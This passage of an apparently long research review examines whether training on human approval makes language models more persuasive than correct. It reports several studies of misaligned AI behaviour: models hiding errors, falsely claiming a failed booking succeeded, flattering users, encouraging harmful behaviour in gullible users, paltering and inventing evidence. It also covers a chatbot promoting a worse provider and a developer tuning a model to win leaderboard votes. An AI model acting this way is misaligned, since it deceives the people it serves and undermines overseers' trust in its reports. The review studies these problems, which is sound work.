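| Financial adviser | 82% | 62% | 21 points |
| None | 64% | 36% | 27 points |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 24 points when it promoted that provider, and the share choosing the worse one by 29 points when it promoted that one. This is close to the equal lift in the example of the 200 answers. People's ability to tell the better provider from the worse, measured by the difference in the last column, fell from 27 points to 22, but with about 300 people in each group, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

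Of the experiments on financial or business advice in this section, this one shows most clearly that people were misled. About two-thirds of those whose chatbot promoted the worse provider chose it, compared with about a third of those with no adviser. Knowing that the bank had an interest made no detectable difference. Competence also offered little protection. Among participants who invested at least 67 units, 88 per cent chose the better provider without advice, but only 48 per cent chose it when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one.

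The advice was bad only because of the instruction. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model 1,000 times to identify the better provider for a randomly drawn amount, it was right 99 per cent of the time. A chatbot that reported the model's answer would have helped most people, especially those who invested less than 67 units. Only 28 per cent of them chose the better provider without a chatbot, apparently because many looked for the lower management fee. When the neutral chatbot recommended the better provider, 74 per cent chose it. Based on the overall results, people would do better with a chatbot than without one if it recommended the better provider more than about 56 per cent of the time.

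The chatbot was more persuasive than members of the public in both directions. Its comparison with professional financial advisers is less certain, because only 200 participants had a professional. The comparison with humans was also slightly uneven, because the chatbot was told to promote a provider, while human advisers had only a bonus to motivate them and might have preferred to be honest.

Greubel and colleagues analysed the conversations to try to explain the chatbot's advantage. The chatbot wrote longer messages and discussed the fees more often, but its advantage remained after they controlled for the types of argument used. Ease of reading and a confident tone can't account for its success, because the human advisers' messages were somewhat easier to read and scored higher for confident, high-status language. The chatbot scored higher for analytical language, but controlling for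 all the measures didn't reduce the gap.

When GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, the chatbot averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7. These ratings accounted for most of the gap, but about six points remained when the researchers also included the language measures. The ratings don't show what made the chatbot persuasive, and GPT-5 mini had itself written the chatbot's messages. Because the chatbot composed its own arguments, the experiment measures the effect of the whole conversation, not the separate effect of specificity or any other feature.

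### Research ideas before and after testing

An investment with a known formula is easier to judge than a proposal for something new. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research proposals with their ratings of the finished research. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote some, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others.

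In an earlier study, experts rated AI research proposals higher than human ones without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one proposal to carry out. People had written 19 of these proposals and AI had written 24. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the central method. Then 58 experts rated the papers and code, again without knowing whether the ideas came from people or AI. The table gives average scores out of 10.

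| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores for effectiveness fell by nearly two points, while the human ideas' scores hardly changed. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the difference was statistically significant on each. After testing, the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects that gap could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the AI's lead disappeared.

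The scores before and after testing were also only weakly related. Among the AI's ideas, those that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Twenty-four ideas are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that the first reviewers could pick out the best ones.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many judged how good an idea would be if it worked. One thought a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the experiments, almost every reviewer considered the results. Reviewers at this stage also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

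Assuming that plans will succeed biases judges towards ambitious ones. Suppose the eight-step plan would earn $100,000 if it worked and nothing if it failed. With a 43 per cent chance of success, it would earn $43,000 on average. A more modest plan with an 80 per cent chance of earning $60,000, and nothing otherwise, would earn $48,000 on average. A judge who considers only what each plan would earn if it worked will choose the eight-step plan, even though it would earn less on average.

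Some of the AI's proposals also included impressive details that weren't practical. One included ratings of the output by native speakers and cultural experts, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI proposals and no human ones. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions, so such details explain only a small part of the fall.

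Differences in how well the researchers carried out the ideas probably don't explain it either. They spent less time on the AI's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. But reviewers gave both sets of projects the same average score for code quality, and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original proposal.

The study shows that expert judges overrated AI proposals compared with human ones. It can't show whether the wording caused this, because the ideas differed too. It also compares one set of ratings with another, although the later reviewers could see experimental results. A newer model might have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers would still have to guess whether an untested idea will work.

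### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

The most direct way to test business advice is to measure how the firms that get it perform. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) did this with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4 business assistant and compared firms' revenues and profits.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. But the assistant made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment nearly 10 per cent worse off, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

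Otis and colleagues found that stronger and weaker performers appeared to ask similar questions and get similar advice. The difference in their results seemed to come from which suggestions the entrepreneurs decided to follow.

Suppose an assistant gives two shopkeepers the same five ideas for raising profit, including lower prices and longer opening hours. One cuts prices below what the shop can afford, and the other stays open later on evenings when there are customers. Both might have given the advice the same rating on the day they read it. An expert might also give it a single grade, even though its value depends on who chooses from the list.

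The trial is better evidence of harm than any rating could be, because it measured financial results. It shows less clearly that the entrepreneurs were misled. The weaker performers may have chosen suggestions that sounded good but were bad for any firm, or suggestions that would have worked in a shop with more customers or cash. To tell which, an experimenter would have to assign the suggestions at random instead of letting the entrepreneurs choose.

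## Does training on human preferences reward persuasion over correctness?

When developers train a model on people's judgments, a feature that misleads judges can spread throughout the model's writing. How far it spreads depends on how closely the judgments follow correctness. Paid annotators usually try to work out which answer is better, while users who click a thumbs-up only report that they liked an answer. Some researchers train models on how much people change their minds, a target that doesn't include correctness at all.

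### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Suppose a reward model gives each answer a score of

a × quality + b × style

In a simplified example, quality and style are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the one with the highest score wins. Real training usually adjusts the model instead of filtering its answers, but it also favors higher-scoring answers.

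The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer's expected gains are therefore

quality: 1.77 × a / √(a² + b²)

style: 1.77 × b / √(a² + b²)

If a is 1 and b is 0.5, quality rises by 1.58 standard deviations, which would put an answer ahead of 94 per cent of the others. If a is only 0.2 and b is still 0.5, quality rises by 0.66 standard deviations, which would put it ahead of about 75 per cent, while style rises by 1.64.

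Even a score that mostly rewards style therefore improves quality, but much less than it could. In the second case, style accounts for 0.82 of the 0.95-point rise in the score. A company that tracks the score, or asks people who share the original judges' tastes, will think its answers have improved far more than they have.

For quality to fall, style has to come at its expense. If the two have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain in quality is

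1.77 × (a + ρb) / √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

which is negative when ρ is below −a/b.

| Weight on quality (a) | Weight on style (b) | Correlation (ρ) | Change in quality | Change in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.66 | +1.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | +1.53 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.43 | +1.63 |

In this model, selection lowers quality only when quality has less weight than style and more style tends to come with less accuracy. Choosing from more than 16 answers multiplies every change in quality by the same factor, so harder selection never turns a gain into a loss.

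### A style that costs accuracy

Warmth seems to be such a style. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher produced warmer versions of 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

The training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points across questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The difference was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and 11 points when they suggested a wrong answer.

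Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained two of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so they had not simply become less capable. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

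These models learned only by copying examples, not from human preferences. But Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more with a chatbot when it was warm, even though its claims were the same. If annotators react similarly, a reward model trained on their choices will score warmer answers higher, and the language model may lose some accuracy as it learns to be warmer.

### Judges who see only part of the work

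A judge who isn't swayed by style can still reward the wrong thing because they lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In their setting, a model takes a series of actions and a judge sees only some of what happens. The judge forms a belief about the rest, estimates how good the whole result is, and chooses between results by the Bradley–Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then favours the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest apparent value, meaning the average value that the judge would estimate. For any policy,

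apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Let P be a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and let T be one that looks best but isn't. The theorem assumes that the same events always give the judge the same evidence. It then says that T must have at least one of two faults compared with P:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the judge overestimates its results by more, and it looks better.
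- *Overjustification*: the judge underestimates its results by less, but the results themselves are worse.

The proof uses only the equation above. T has a higher apparent value than P and a lower true value, so overestimates minus underestimates must be larger for T. T must therefore have larger overestimates than P, smaller underestimates, or both.

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with a model that installs software while the judge reads a log. The model can hide error messages, so when a program is missing from the log, the judge can't tell whether its installation failed or the model never tried it. A judge who rarely suspects hiding will prefer a log with no entry to one with an error, so training teaches the model to hide its failures. In another version, a successful installation may also leave no entry in the log. If the judge is too suspicious to assume success, the model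 learns to prove that it did the work by printing long reports, which the judge would rather not read.

A business plan can hide bad news in the same way as the log. The plan for the price cut could truthfully forecast higher revenue but leave out the cost of serving the extra customers. An owner who took the missing costs as good news would prefer this plan to one that showed profit falling.

The theorem doesn't predict how large either fault will be, and it describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may never reach. It also assumes that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, not on what the model says about it. A model giving advice has more freedom, because it writes the account that the judge reads.

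### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether standard RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more correct. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, and they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

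For the stories, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they used a simpler stand-in that rewarded a program if it passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. They chose this because a pilot study had found that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

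| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. In programming, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs. In the first row, wrong verdicts rose much more than approval, which implies that people also rejected more correct answers. This resembles the last row in the example of the 200 answers, where polish made people less able to tell right from wrong.

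The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. One model supported its answer to a question about open-access journals with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed all of those tests but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's program.

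In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a less alarming explanation. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but during training the code cut them to 482. For most questions, the remaining text was not enough to work out the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it had to score the argument using only the question and the two possible answers.

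In the formula, the weight on quality was close to zero. The model couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model had little ability to recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, and to argue for whichever answer had that letter.

They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a model that could read whole stories, had it write an argument before its answer, and gave the stories to the reward model as well. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original experiment.

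With the stories cut again but the other changes kept, accuracy was much lower than with full stories, though it no longer fell as the score rose. The older model, or the lack of reasoning before the answer, must therefore have contributed to the original result along with the missing text.

Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still consider their models an example of unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as such.

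Withholding the text is a reasonable way to study judges who can't check an answer, and earlier research had done the same, though its judges had other help. But the paper presented the experiment as standard practice and mentioned neither the cuts nor the missing stories. In the repaired version, which is closer to what a careful developer would do, training made the model more correct. The story experiments therefore don't establish that ordinary RLHF favours persuasion over correctness.

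The human results are more robust. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever had gone wrong in the training. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less, so the choice of training target made a difference. The criticism also weakens the programming result less. The code had cut about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues, who didn't rerun the programming experiment, would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

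They also did not use human judges, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors were harder to spot. A model can become more accurate overall while its errors become more misleading. Suppose the repaired training had raised the share of wrong answers that judges accepted from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as the original training did. With accuracy of 49 per cent before and 72 per cent after, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would still have fallen, from 24 to 20 per cent. People would be better off on average, even though they would catch a smaller share of the errors.

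The flawed version may also resemble strategic advice more than it resembles reading comprehension. Someone who rates a plan for entering a new market is much like the reward model, in that they have a question, some options and an argument, but no text that contains the answer. The chatbot may know little about the firm beyond what the owner typed. A developer can fix the story task by supplying the full story, but the results of a plan are unavailable until the firm tries it.

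### Training on users' approval

Users get fewer instructions than annotators and have less reason to check an answer before rating it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began rolling it back on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

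Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI decided to trust the trial. Much like the new reward, the trial measured whether users liked the answers, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that users liked. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery.

The case is good evidence that the problem can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence that the clicks caused it, because the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish separate tests of each change. Flattery also differs from fluent or detailed error, though it could lead to the same bad decision if the software firm's owner already wanted the price cut.

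Meta deliberately varied how much weight training gave to users' approval (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers measured approval by the heart emojis that users of the company's chatbot could attach to replies, which they did for about one message in 1,000. They trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

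| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users, compared with no weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

As the weight on hearts increased, the predicted hearts rose but the helpfulness score fell. Safety scores fell too. The most visible change in the replies was a more positive and bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", which may well attract hearts but doesn't make the reply more helpful.

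The helpfulness score came from annotators' choices, so its fall shows that users' clicks and annotators' judgments favor different replies. We can't tell whether the replies became less accurate, since Han and colleagues report no measure of accuracy. With the smaller weight, helpfulness fell only slightly, which suggests that a developer can use some feedback from users without losing much helpfulness.

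People may approve of advice that harms their judgment. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI writing habits, describes three experiments with 2,405 participants that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. In these experiments, advice that validated people's behaviour made them surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, but they still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

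Averages can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a flight with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

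In another task, users asked for support with personal problems. When only 2 per cent of them would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave the other users normal advice. A company looking at average approval, or at a random sample of conversations, could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language also often showed little change.

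The simulated users made the pattern easy to learn, because the researchers wrote the 2 per cent as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and real people rarely show these traits so clearly. The experiment is a warning about what the incentive can produce, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of what happens to a model's claims, using a simulated shop. The paper follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in defining bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. In the shop, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a high-resolution screen, but could see only the prices. The chatbot had the product details, though these sometimes didn't mention the feature.

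The table shows how often a Llama model with eight billion parameters said that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after training on customer satisfaction.

| What the product details said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose a product is equally likely to have the feature or lack it, and the details always show which. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from the original model would be true 88 per cent of the time, compared with only 59 per cent after training. Satisfaction still rose, and more than 80 per cent of the replies got the top rating.

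The model hadn't lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it separately how likely each claim was to be true and compared these probabilities with what it told customers. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the two. It is 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. (A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, since a consistent liar isn't indifferent to truth.) Training raised the index by 0.285, mostly because the model became less committed to reporting what it believed.

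Much of the harm came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Checking each statement for accuracy would not catch it. After training, paltering in a reply lowered the customer's benefit from the purchase by an estimated 0.89 points on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 before training.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained these models with a larger Llama model, rather than real people, playing the customer. The simulated customer chose the more satisfying of two conversations before seeing whether the purchase had met its needs. As training went on, its satisfaction rose while the real value of its purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. The paper proposes showing the judge simulated results before it chooses.

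The simulated shop also rewarded deception unusually strongly, because the customer depended entirely on the chatbot and rated it before seeing the product. In a wider test with 100 kinds of assistant, the same training raised each form of bullshit by less than 10 percentage points. These figures are approximate, because another language model judged which replies counted as bullshit, and human raters agreed poorly with each other when they judged this. The shop chatbot's claims about product features are easier to check and are better evidence.

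### Training for persuasion itself

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked about a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An AI with web access then checked the 466,769 factual claims the models had made. Its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

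One of the training methods closely resembles the best-of-16 example. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. With Llama models, this method moved opinions a further 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

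Another method trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It had no significant effect on persuasion, but the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. Training on persuasive conversations therefore does not necessarily make a model less accurate; the loss of accuracy came with the method that selected for persuasion.

The study also has direct evidence about specificity. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

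Claims were also less accurate when the model made more of them. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive produced 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with an average of about one per conversation across the study.

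The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the researchers detected no extra effect of false claims after controlling for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of evidence, and models that supplied a lot of it made more mistakes. In the formula's terms, the number of claims acted like a style that trades off against accuracy.

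The researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so the instruction to use facts may have changed the replies in other ways. The participants also judged political opinions, most of which have no right answer. Still, the results fit the finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers, and the sample was far larger than theirs.

A later experiment had nearly the opposite result for the two kinds of training. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in three stages. It first learned from conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing requests to be more persuasive. It then learned to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. The researchers had 835 Americans read either a neutral text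 or texts on ten political issues written by GPT-4 or one of the three versions of the Llama model.

The model trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than the one trained only on conspiracy texts (d = 0.30). The final stage, preference training, added almost nothing (d = 0.03). Each group had only about 167 people, so the study could have missed a real gain of 0.2. GPT-4 also did no better than the neutral text, so the test may not have been very sensitive.

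The methods also differed. Dalmiere and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old arguments, while Hackenburg and colleagues chose among new replies during each conversation. Training on preference data doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive, even when the preferences are for persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of the texts, so we can't tell from their experiment whether training for persuasion made the texts less accurate.

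Full reinforcement learning for persuasion has had much larger effects on honesty, though so far with an AI audience. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor was supposed to argue only from a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims it made up. It was rewarded almost entirely for increasing the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

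The smaller model, acting as prosecutor, faced a sceptical juror whose belief in the defendant's guilt started at 10 per cent. It initially raised that belief by 49 percentage points, and after 100 training steps it raised it by 86. Over the same period, the number of claims it made up rose from about one per trial to more than six. Its habit of making things up carried over to tasks outside the training, where it had to persuade someone to view a house or change their diet.

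False information was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, which seems to conflict with the political study. This may be because a political debater can always look for another true fact, while a prosecutor with a short list of evidence soon runs out. An AI juror may also be more easily persuaded by invented facts than a person would be. Logical argument was associated with large changes in belief too, so the reward didn't require dishonesty, but it didn't distinguish good arguments from invented facts.

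Some of the made-up claims look more like errors than lies. When asked whether their own made-up claims were true, the models often classified them as true, and they became worse at recognising the same claims as made up as training went on. Teaching them to detect made-up claims did not reliably make them more honest. The best balance between persuasion and honesty came from telling the model which tactics were acceptable, training it on a few honest examples, and reducing its reward when it used dishonest tactics. On this test, small models trained this way achieved about the same balance as GPT-5.5.

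## Can the effect of style be taken out of scores and reward models?

Since 2024, ranking sites have subtracted an estimate of style's effect from their scores, and researchers have tried similar corrections on reward models.

### How style control works

Chatbot Arena, the website that ranks models by visitors' votes, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a strength. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added terms for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which in simplified form is

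log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in lists) + …

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Logistic regression estimates the strengths and weights from the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with a rival. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If style contributes 0.5 to that figure, the difference in strength is 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095, and the adjusted win rate is

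1 / (1 + exp(0.095)) = 48%.

The model gets more votes than its rival, but it would narrowly lose if both wrote answers of the same length and format.

A style advantage of 0.5 would be unusually large. LMSYS put the weight of length at 0.249. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, the model's answers would have to be two standard deviations longer than its rival's to reach 0.5. If they were only one standard deviation longer, the adjusted win rate would be 54 per cent and the model would stay ahead.

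LMSYS also included the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages, but their weights were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When it left length out of the formula, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The estimated effect of one feature therefore depends on which other features the formula includes.

The adjustment moved some models a long way. Models with scores too close to separate share a rank.

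| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

Users had wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and style seemed to be part of the reason. The new ranking matched their experience better, but that doesn't prove it was more accurate.

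Style control is still part of the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In April 2025 Arena published a version that also counts emojis and classifies each answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for AI search, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it began correcting some votes for two other biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

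### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

LMSYS adapted its method from earlier work on AI judges. In the AlpacaEval test, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change the result. The baseline model won 64.3 per cent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when they asked it to be as detailed as possible, and 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be concise.

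To correct this, they fitted a formula that predicts the win rate from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each request. They set the length term to zero to predict the win rate if both answers were equally long. The detailed version's win rate was then 51.6 per cent and the concise version's was 41.9 per cent. The remaining gap may be bias that the formula missed, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

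The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which is evidence that the AI judge's ranking moved closer to human votes. But LMSYS had not yet adjusted those votes for style, so the increase isn't evidence that the ranking became more correct.

A developer could exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression would attribute their losses to length and predict that the model would do much better with longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, its win rate was 3.7 per cent without the correction and 25.9 per cent with it. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2 per cent.

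### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 was an unplanned test of which answers voters prefer. The version that ranked second on LMArena was an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version for human preference. The site published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, in which it consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emojis. The released model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

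With style control, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Rank exaggerates differences in score, since neighbouring models often had almost the same score, but length and formatting seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions.

Some of the rest may be due to aspects of style that the formula didn't yet include. The experimental version was among the models that dropped when Arena controlled for emojis and tone as well as formatting.

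Luck may also have helped. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The 10 points are only an example, and Arena criticised a similar simulation by Singh and colleagues for choosing its spread arbitrarily. Meta's variants may also have differed in quality, and if so, testing them would have helped it find a better one.

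The experimental version may also have given better answers to the questions visitors asked. The votes show that a developer could tune a model to win votes and that the style control of the time removed only a little of the model's advantage, but the votes alone don't show whether its answers were more or less correct.

### What reward models overrate

During training, a reward model scores a huge number of answers that no person will read, so any correction for style has to be built into the scores. The first step is to find out which features the reward model overrates.

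*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so side effects of rewriting are less likely to explain the result.

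Three people, four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged each pair. Across the five features, the models' choice conflicted with the majority of people in 39.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

Reward models and AI judges both chose vague answers much more often than people did, even though most of the questions were about research on language technology, where a vague answer is of little use. This result is surprising because much other research finds that detail impresses people. In an example from the paper, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one is that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being.

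Specific advice therefore doesn't always score higher. A chatbot trained with one of these reward models might learn to make broad claims that nobody can refute, while one trained directly on people's choices might learn to add detail. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues defined vagueness as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones, so the models may have been rewarding the number of points covered. That would also be a poor way to judge advice, but it is a different fault from rewarding vagueness.

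The matching was also imperfect. In the paper's example for length, the longer answer adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, so it is more specific as well as longer.

Some of these preferences may have come from the training data. In a sample of the training data for the four reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. A mild preference in the data can become a strong one in a reward model, which may use the feature as a shortcut for predicting the annotators' choice.

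### Corrections to reward models

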